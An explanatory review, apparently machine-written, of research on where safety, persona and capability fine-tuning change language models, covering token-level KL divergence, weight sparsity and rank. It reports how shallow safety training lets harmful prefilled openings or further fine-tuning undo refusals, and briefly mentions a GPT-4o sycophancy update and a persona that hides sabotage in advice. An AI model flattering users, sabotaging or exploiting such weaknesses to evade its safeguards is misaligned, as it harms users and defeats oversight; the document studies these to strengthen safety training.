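# Whether safety, persona and capability fine-tuning change a language model in different places

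## What fine-tuning changes, and what it means for a change to be thin

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Developers use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, to give it a steady character, and to make it better at mathematics or programming. It is not yet known whether these kinds of training change a model in different places. A common claim is that safety training is thinner than the other kinds, meaning roughly that it changes little of the model and is easy to undo. If the claim is true, people who audit models would have a better idea of where to look, and people who publish a model's weights would need to consider that others could easily remove its safety training by training it further. But the claim combines several measurements that do not always agree.

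### From base model to assistant

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model has a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, which passes to the next layer. How a layer transforms its input depends on the model's weights, which are billions of stored numbers. Only training changes the weights, whereas the activations change with every new text.

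Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in text. Over trillions of tokens, it compares the model's predictions with the real tokens and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real ones more likely. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant, and it may well respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Post-training is all the training that follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which is a convenient example because all its data and intermediate checkpoints are public. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training. The reasoning variant, Olmo 3 Think, was post-trained with three methods in sequence.

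Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example responses written by people or other models. The smaller Olmo 3 Think model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 2.27 million such examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each come with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's probabilities before DPO. Unlike conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO does not use a separate reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes.

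*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that needs no example responses. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3 weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward across all attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

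LoRA restricts how the weights can change, and a trainer can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. The width of the narrow matrices, called the rank, limits the number of independent directions in which the layer's output can change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is under 1%.

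### Safety, persona and capability

Safety fine-tuning is training meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful outputs. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used very little of it. Its training set of 1,000 examples included 13 toxic or malevolent prompts, with answers written to decline, wholly or in part, and explain why. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

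Persona fine-tuning changes a model's consistent character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. They first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model then played the character to produce the preferred responses for DPO, and the small model's ordinary answers served as the rejected ones. Finally, they used SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which the new character described itself or talked with a copy of itself.

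Capability fine-tuning is meant to improve a model's performance on tasks or give it new knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after SFT, 70.7% after DPO, 72.5% after RLVR, and 78.1% after three more weeks of RLVR.

These definitions are based on the trainer's goal or, for personas, on the result, but a single behaviour can fit more than one of them. Sycophancy, for example, seems to be a matter of both persona and safety. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* discussed the episode as a problem with ChatGPT's default personality. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that such behaviour can raise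 safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional over-reliance. Maiya and colleagues include "sycophantic" in their list of personas, along with "misaligned", a character that hides sabotage in helpful-looking advice and so is clearly a safety failure as well.

Refusal is even harder to classify. When asked where to buy steroids, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B in the experiments of Maiya and colleagues answered flatly that it couldn't help. The sarcastic version made a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one offered a metaphor about rivers and stone. Nearly all the words had changed, but every version still declined, and that decision is what safety training is about. Developers treat refusal both as a rule triggered by certain requests and as something that a certain sort of character does. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026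 relies mostly on broad principles and judgment but keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviours. To the extent that refusal follows from character, training the character is safety training. Lambert and colleagues also list safety as a core skill next to mathematics and coding, which makes it look like a capability.

### Three places to look for a change

Changes from fine-tuning can be located by their position in the output. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three.

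It can also be a question about weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows how many changed, by how much, and in which layers. Or it can be a question about activations, which we can study by giving both models the same sentences and comparing their internal vectors. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared directions, which are lines in activation space along which some property varies. They subtracted the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones, and checked whether the resulting direction was the same before and after post-training. They did the same for refusal.

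A change can be small in one of these places and large in another. Lin and colleagues compare the base and fine-tuned models at each output position given the same preceding text, so once that text includes "I can't", the base model will often continue with a refusal too. Safety training makes much of its difference near the start of an answer, where changing a few tokens can lead to a completely different answer.

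A prompt can change a language model's activations and answers considerably without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt with three worked examples that let some base models match or beat their fine-tuned counterparts as assistants.

Suppose a base model gives a helpful opening a probability of 51% and a refusing one 49%. A tiny change in its weights or activations can make the refusal more likely. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, the same change would leave the most likely token as it was, and so would a much bigger one. Large changes in weights or activations can therefore have no visible effect on the text when no two options were close in probability.

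### What "thin" can mean

The suspicion that post-training does not go deep dates from 2023, when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. To explain this, they proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many styles of text it has already seen. The hypothesis was about assistants in general. A later version is specific to safety, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises it as small reorientations of decision directions.

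The evidence in 2023 was about the amount of data. Since then, people have called a change thin, shallow or superficial because it shows in few tokens, alters few weights, has low rank, sits in few layers, or is easy to remove. These are different properties, and a change can have one without another. For example, adding a different small number to each diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of the weights, but the change has the highest possible rank. Adding the same small number to every entry alters all 16.8 million weights, but the change has rank one. LoRA resembles the second case because it trains few numbers, but their product generally changes every entry of the matrix.

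The choice of measure can also decide the verdict. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted as superficial whatever a base model gains from a change to its final output layer alone. By that test safety was superficial and grade-school mathematics was not, since a gap to the fully trained model remained. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nothing privileges the output layer. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights *θ*, reaches a score *δ* on a task *T*:

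*C*(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub> | *θ*) = min { len(*P*) : score(*P*<sub>*θ*</sub>) ≥ *δ* }

The program may contain a prompt, some training data or a LoRA adapter, so these can all be compared on one scale. The length of the shortest program can't be computed, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. None of the three base models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. By this measure the skill is superficial, though it is deep by the other. The result also depends on the target score. In the experiments in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), about 100 examples were enough to improve a model's style and formatting, but its reasoning kept improving with more examples.

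Few tokens, few weights, low rank and few layers all describe the size of a change. "Easy to remove" describes how robust the change is to further intervention, and none of the other four entails it. If a behaviour depends on a single direction, someone who knows the direction and can edit activations can easily remove it. A month of training on medical questions might still leave the behaviour intact, and may be less likely to disturb a single direction by accident. A change spread over every layer may also be fragile, if a small correction near the output can cancel its effect. Claims about ease of removal should therefore specify the method. The personas of Maiya and colleagues came from LoRA adapters of rank 64, a low-rank change by construction, yet the paper calls the change deep because the characters held up better than prompted or steered ones when users tried to talk the model out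 of them. This is evidence of robustness to prompting, which is different from robustness to further training.

Papers often mix these senses. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) use "shallow alignment" to mean alignment that later post-training can remove, and a page later they describe alignment as concentrated in a response's opening tokens. Both may be true of the same model, but each needs its own evidence.

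### Why comparisons mislead

Even with the terms fixed, the three kinds of training are hard to compare, because they usually differ in method, amount of data and stage as well as content. In the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, safety accounts for 89,642 examples, about 4%, while mathematics, science and coding make up about 72%, some eighteen times as many. Safety prompts are about 6% of the DPO data, and the RLVR data has no safety category. If capability training were found to have changed more of this model's weights than safety training had, the explanation might be the nature of refusal, or it might be that capability training used more examples and an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

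The training method alone can matter a great deal. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development checkpoint that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Continuing SFT on responses from a stronger model lowered the average to 64.5. DPO raised it to 72.9, with responses from the same stronger model as the preferred responses and those from a much weaker model as the rejected ones.

A training stage can also affect behaviour it does not target. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think was 65.3 after DPO, 68.8 after RLVR and 83.6 after the longer RLVR run, although the RLVR data had no safety category. Latif and colleagues examined five 7-billion-parameter models that had gone straight from the Olmo 3 base model to reinforcement learning on different tasks. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 10.3% for the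 model trained on precise instruction following, 35.1% for the one trained on mathematics and 55.7% for the one trained on general chat. These models shared a starting point and a broad method, so the content of the training probably does matter. However, the data and rewards both differed between runs, and Latif and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion about reasoning training from their Olmo comparisons.

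Persona studies are also hard to compare with safety studies. Maiya and colleagues used LoRA to train models that had already been through their developers' post-training. LoRA limits the rank of a weight change to a number the trainers choose, so comparing the rank of these persona changes with that of safety training on full weights would mostly measure that choice. A fair test has to train different behaviours into copies of one model, using the same method and equal amounts of data.

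## Which output tokens change

Studies of output tokens rarely meet that standard. Most compare a finished model with its base model, and each uses a different measure and different text. They still matter because much of the case for calling safety training thin rests on them.

### Measuring the change at one position

Let *p* be the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities at one position and *q* the base model's, given the same preceding text. The most common measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

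KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*. It is zero when the models agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping *p* and *q* generally changes the result.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this problem. It measures how far each model is from the average of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

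JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

The result is the same in either order and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose safety training raises the probability of a refusing first token, such as "Sorry", from 2% to 96%. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the KL divergence at that position is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.02) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.98), or about 3.59 nats. Raising the probability of a later token from 50% to 55% adds only 0.005 nats. On a graph of divergence by position, the first token would be a sharp peak and the later change would be invisible, but 300 such changes would add up to 1.5 nats, about 30% of the total.

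The share of the change that falls on the first token also depends on the measure. The first token has a JS divergence of 0.56 and each of the 300 later tokens has about 0.00125, so the later tokens together make up about 40% of the total. If we count only positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the first is the only one of the 301 that changed.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Early work found mainly changes of style. Lin and colleagues examined 1,000 answers from the chat version of Llama-2-7B and found that the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words of refusal or caution such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that carried facts mostly did not change, such as the breed's name, weight and length in an answer about the Chihuahua.

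Ranks can miss large changes in probability, since a token that goes from 40% to 90% may rank first both times. But Lin and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which likewise fell over the course of the answer. They used many kinds of instructions as prompts, so an early peak is not by itself evidence of safety training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then computed the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token of those answers. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

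Qi and colleagues also tested how much the opening words of a response matter. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. When they made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and then continue on its own, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Beginning with only "I apologize" had less effect, lowering the Llama base model's rate to 14.4%.

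Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the first few output tokens most.

Safety training probably produces this pattern by default. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from the first word almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that because the base model already predicts well how a refusal continues, SFT and DPO have little to correct after the opening, and most of the adjustment to the weights comes from the early tokens.

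A chat model differs from its base model in much more than safety, so some of the peak that Qi and colleagues found may come from the model learning to open answers like an assistant.

### Reasoning training also changes few tokens

If changing only a few tokens were specific to safety training, capability training should change more of them. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, studied Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR. One version was trained with DAPO, which has no penalty for drifting away from the base model. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with a more constrained method.

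In the trained models' own solutions to 2024 AIME problems, JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start, fell in the middle, and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions were less regular, with spikes scattered throughout.

RLVR seldom promoted a token to which the base model gave low probability, even at positions where the models diverged strongly. At those positions, over 80% of the DAPO model's top-ranked tokens were among the base model's top three, and over 90% of the SimpleRL model's were. The type of token poorly predicted where the models would differ. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet at most of its occurrences the two models hardly differed.

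Meng and colleagues tested whether these few positions account for the improvement by swapping tokens between the two models. In one version, the base model wrote the solution, but the RLVR model chose the token wherever the JS divergence passed a threshold. In the other, the RLVR model wrote the solution and the base model chose the tokens at those positions. The results for the 2024 problems are below, leaving out swaps in which both models gave the same token.

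| RLVR method | Main writer | Tokens swapped per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 3.86% (about 38) | 8.23% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RLVR model | 5% (about 29) | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 7.8% (about 280) | 8.23% | over 44% |
| DAPO | RLVR model | 10.1% (about 173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, swapping about 13 tokens per solution, or 1.53% of tokens, raised the base model's score from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own score. Overall, swapping roughly 1 to 10% of tokens recovers most or all of the gain from fine-tuning.

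The base model could not have done this alone, because the experiment needs the RLVR model to find the positions and supply the tokens. But the results are strong evidence that the improvement does not depend on small changes everywhere.

A companion study from the same team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), compared ways of choosing which tokens to replace. Replacing 5–30% of the base model's tokens, depending on the criterion, was enough to match the RLVR model's accuracy. About 10% was enough when the tokens chosen were those whose probability RLVR had sharply lowered. Choosing tokens by KL divergence required clearly more replacements, and random replacement raised accuracy much more slowly. The size of a divergence is therefore only a rough guide to its importance. The same caution applies to the safety studies, many of which report only size.

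Neither a small number of changed tokens nor a peak at the start therefore distinguishes safety training from reasoning training. They may still differ in how the changed tokens produce their effect. Five words at the beginning were enough to prevent nearly all of the base models' harmful answers. In mathematics, accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, and the full gain took between 13 and 280 of them. This may be because a refusal usually depends on one decision, while a long solution can go wrong in many places.

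The training method seems to make a larger difference. Meng and colleagues also used the 2024 AIME problems to measure a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with SFT. It had many more high-divergence positions than the DAPO version, and its divergence was higher throughout the response, though it still peaked near the start. All these models were solving the same problems, so the subject matter alone can't explain why SFT changed so much more.

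The companion study offers a partial explanation. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When RLVR trains on a token with probability π, its push on the scores is proportional to 1 − π. The same factor appears in SFT. A token with a probability of 2% therefore gets a push about 98 times as large as one with a probability of 99%, other things being equal.

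In RLVR the model writes its own training text, so most of the tokens were already likely. SFT responses may contain unlikely tokens anywhere, although refusals become predictable after the first few words. If this account is right, the number of changed tokens depends largely on how unlikely the training text was under the model before fine-tuning, whether the text taught refusal or algebra.

The companion study tested one part of this by training another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while excluding the least likely tokens from its attempts. Even a mild filter substantially reduced the final accuracy, so much of the useful learning apparently took place on those rare tokens.

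### Why the choice of text matters

Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers written by a different model, while Meng and colleagues measured it on the RLVR models' own solutions, so an early peak means different things in the two studies.

If the safety-trained model's predictions agree with the base model's after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model has little tendency to stop once it has started answering. Anyone who can supply the opening of an answer can exploit this weakness. If the text is instead the safety-trained model's own refusal, matching predictions after "I cannot" show only that the base model can also continue a refusal. They don't show whether the safety-trained model can recover from a harmful opening.

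The average KL divergence between two models can also depend on which responses a researcher uses to measure it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after training on a larger model's reasoning about safety. The average divergence was lower on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the unsafe responses came from behavior retained from the original model.

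Which tokens are identified as "safety tokens" also depends on the text searched. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for them in the safety-trained model's own answers to harmful questions. *SafeSteer* (2026), which trains only on selected tokens, reports that when the unmodified model writes the text instead, the selection consists mostly of line breaks and other formatting, and safety suffers badly. When responses are cut to a single token, its method finds only openers such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With longer responses, it can find words from the explanation for the refusal.

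The KL divergences at each position add up to the divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers only when they are averaged over answers that the first model writes. Qi and colleagues say that most of the KL "budget" of safety training goes to the first few tokens, but they used harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo that the chat models would rarely write. Their curve is therefore good evidence about what happens after a harmful opening, but weaker evidence about how the total change is divided along the answers that the chat models normally give.

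*Features as Rewards* (2026), a study of factual accuracy, has a tidier design because it always puts the model that wrote the response first in the KL formula. A fair comparison of safety and reasoning would do this for both, and would also need a reasoning counterpart to the harmful opening. For mathematics, that might be the first few lines of a wrong solution, to test whether the RLVR model corrects the mistake more often than the base model. The swapping experiments provide some evidence on this, because in one version the base model writes most of the text, and swapping in a few percent of the tokens still recovered the gain.

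### Safety training that reaches further into the answer

Safety fine-tuning can also change later tokens, even with little data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original responses to keep the rest of its behaviour stable. Afterwards, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on a benchmark of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

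The order of the training examples can also matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to train models that started without built-in safety guardrails. One recipe shuffled the data. Another sorted it from easy to hard, split it into three stages, and after each stage updated the reference model that DPO compares probabilities against. The staged recipe extended the safety training's effect beyond the first few tokens and matched the safety of ordinary DPO with 75% of the data.

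*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the important tokens instead. Its models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, first assess the user's real intent, then write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. A prompt specifies this format, and reinforcement learning improves the decisions. Under the same prompt, the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. The change still came mostly before the reply, though no longer in the first few tokens. Forcing the untrained model to write "refuse" was enough to produce a safe reply every time.

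The prompt itself had a large effect. When following this format, both the trained and the untrained model differed sharply from the ordinary model at the first token and stayed different throughout.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more extensive change in *SAVeR²*. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and the answer consistent, and offering something useful. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts.

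Sun and colleagues report that result as a curve of averages and do not state which model wrote the responses. A few large changes at different places in each response could produce a similarly high average at every position without every token changing. In the mathematics solutions of Meng and colleagues, for example, the spikes are scattered but their average is fairly smooth.

Other recent safety work deliberately targets the early tokens. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had a safety instruction in its prompt, using 500 harmful examples and text written by the model without the instruction. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at tokens that signal compliance, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". Fu and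 colleagues then trained models to match the instructed copy on text the models had written themselves. The updates concentrated near the early decision to comply or refuse, and the models became more resistant to jailbreaks that adapt to their target. Safety training can evidently be made more robust without extending its changes to later tokens.

*EOPSA* (2026) also trains a student model to match a safer teacher. Although the procedure is meant only to improve safety, more than half of the measured divergence between the two models had no clear connection with safety. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of the tokens on which the models diverged and 48.3% of the total KL divergence. The rest were mainly function words and other stylistic tokens.

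### The gap in the evidence on personas

Very few studies appear to have made this kind of measurement on persona training. The closest work is *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's next-token probabilities after a prompt that conveys an identity with those after a neutral prompt. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of at least 33,000 accounted for over 90% of the JS divergence at the first token of the answer. Most were the beginnings of words associated with the identity. This result covers only one position, so it doesn't show how many positions shift, and the identity came from a prompt rather than from training.

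Character training might mainly change tokens early in an answer, even though sarcasm or poetry has to show in every sentence, because the early text makes the later style predictable. After two sarcastic sentences, a base model would probably continue sarcastically too, so the divergence measured on the character's own answers might fade as it does in a refusal. Measuring on neutral answers could give a much flatter curve. The personas that Maiya and colleagues trained would be good for testing this, but a flat curve would be hard to interpret because their recipe ended with SFT, which also changed tokens throughout the response in the mathematics experiments.

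## How much of the weights change, and why the training method matters

SFT also changes far more of a model's weights than reinforcement learning usually does. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and general instruction following, so it bears on safety only indirectly. But the gap is large enough that, when two behaviours are trained with different methods, it could hide a difference between the behaviours or be mistaken for one.

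### Sparsity, norm and rank

Δ*W* is the change that training makes to one weight matrix. Its sparsity is the share of its entries that are zero, meaning weights that training left unchanged. Its norm is its overall size. Researchers usually use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its rank, as with LoRA, is the number of independent output directions it affects.

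Sparsity, rank and norm don't determine one another. The diagonal and constant changes described earlier differ in sparsity and rank but can have the same norm. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry changes 0.1% of the weights, and the change has full rank. Adding 0.000316 to every entry changes all the weights, and the change has rank one. Both changes have a norm of about 0.316.

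The two changes also have quite different effects. The diagonal change always alters the output by 1% of the input's length. The constant change doesn't alter the output when the input's entries sum to zero, but alters it by 31.6% of the input's length when they are all equal. Very small changes to individual weights can have a large effect if their effects add together.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

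In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training such as DPO. Training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. In the SFT models they examined, only 6–15% were unchanged.

Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, applied directly to the base model, 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged. The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. Only the layer normalization weights, which rescale activations, hardly moved. In the four models where rank was measured, the weight changes had an average rank of 99.2–99.8% of the maximum.

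That last figure is less informative than it looks, because rank counts a direction however weak it is, and rounding can create new ones. If rounding erased a random 80% of the entries in the constant matrix above, the result would almost certainly have full rank. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, a 2026 study of models that reason about images, examined the strength of the directions instead. It found that the updates in middle-to-late layers were concentrated in a relatively small number of dominant directions.

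Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed in the original run. The new models scored at least as well as the old ones, and every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its final value in the original run. Training the other weights was evidently unnecessary, although identifying them took a full training run.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing the penalty for drifting away from the starting model had little effect on how many weights changed, with 68.8% staying the same without the penalty and 69.8% with it. The source of the training text mattered much more.

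| Model | Method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | The model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT in repeated rounds | The model's own correct answers, sampled afresh | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | Unfamiliar responses | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | DPO | Responses made familiar by SFT | 81.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | Unfamiliar responses | 7.7% |

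DPO on unfamiliar text changed almost all the weights, while SFT on the model's own text changed very few. The comparison isn't clean, because some of these models are public checkpoints whose full training settings are unknown. But it is consistent with the explanation from token-level work that SFT produces the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

### Rounding and the threshold for "unchanged"

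These percentages describe the weights as stored. All ten models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three significant digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical RLVR step changes a weight by around 0.000001, so if a program adds each step directly to the stored weight, rounding removes the change every time.

Many training programs avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where small steps accumulate. Even then, the bfloat16 version of that weight changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction. Near 0.0002, bfloat16 values are much closer together, so a single step is enough to change a weight of that size.

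*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights can change all of them, whereas direct bfloat16 updates need a higher learning rate to make up for the steps lost to rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) gives an extreme example from reinforcement learning, where the training program regularly sends new weights to the program that generates the model's attempts. About 99% of the bfloat16 weights can be unchanged since the last transfer, even though nearly all the 32-bit weights have changed.

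The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that rule, 96.0% of the weights stayed the same in a model trained with KTO, a relative of DPO. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, the figure drops to 71.8%. For a DeepSeek mathematics model, the same change in threshold lowers the figure only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

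Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a fixed threshold suits bfloat16 badly. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although more than 100 bfloat16 values lie between the two. Their own test compares the change with the size of the weight:

|*w*<sub>new</sub> − *w*<sub>old</sub>| ≤ 0.001 × max(|*w*<sub>new</sub>|, |*w*<sub>old</sub>|)

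If a weight counts as unchanged only when its bfloat16 value is identical before and after training, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. RLVR therefore still changes fewer weights than SFT under this better measurement, though the updates to some RLVR models look much less sparse than the earlier figures suggested.

The sparsity doesn't persist under all training settings. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of it disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also identifies the learning rate as the main control. Reinforcement learning normally uses a low learning rate because a higher one can make the model's behaviour unstable, which in those experiments happened above about 0.000005.

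The optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compares the usual choice, AdamW, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients have been small. SGD does not, so rounding erases more of its steps and its updates are much sparser. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity also falls gradually as RLVR continues.

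The norm of the weight change can be measured without choosing a threshold. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average norm of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for SFT, a ratio of nearly 250. A low learning rate also reduces the norm, so this gap is not purely an effect of the training objective.

### The main directions of a weight matrix

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pieces of rank one:

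*W* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> σ<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each piece responds to one input pattern, *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, and adds an output pattern, *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, with strength σ<sub>*i*</sub>, called the singular value. The strongest pieces are the principal directions. Training can change their strengths or rotate them so that the layer responds most strongly to different patterns.

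Zhu and colleagues measured how much training changed the principal directions and singular values of the weights in several models. RLVR barely rotated the directions and left the singular values almost identical, while SFT rotated the directions much further and changed the values more. The most useful comparison is in Qwen3-14B, where SFT and reinforcement learning started separately from the same base model and reached similar mathematics scores, so a different task or starting point can't explain the gap. Models trained with DPO to follow instructions showed the same pattern as those trained with RLVR.

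Part of the result follows from size alone. A standard theorem limits how far the leading directions can turn:

sin θ ≤ ‖Δ*W*‖<sub>2</sub> / γ

Here θ is the largest angle of rotation. ‖Δ*W*‖<sub>2</sub> is the most that the weight difference can change the output for an input of length one. γ is the gap between the weakest singular value in the leading group and the next one down. A small enough update can't rotate the leading directions far, whatever the model was trained to do.

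Zhu and colleagues argue that each step of reinforcement learning has to be small because it keeps the model's output probabilities close to their current values, and that the structure of the pretrained weights then steers the step away from the principal directions. In support, they compared five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the weights changed in both runs of a pair made up about 58% of those changed in either, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance.

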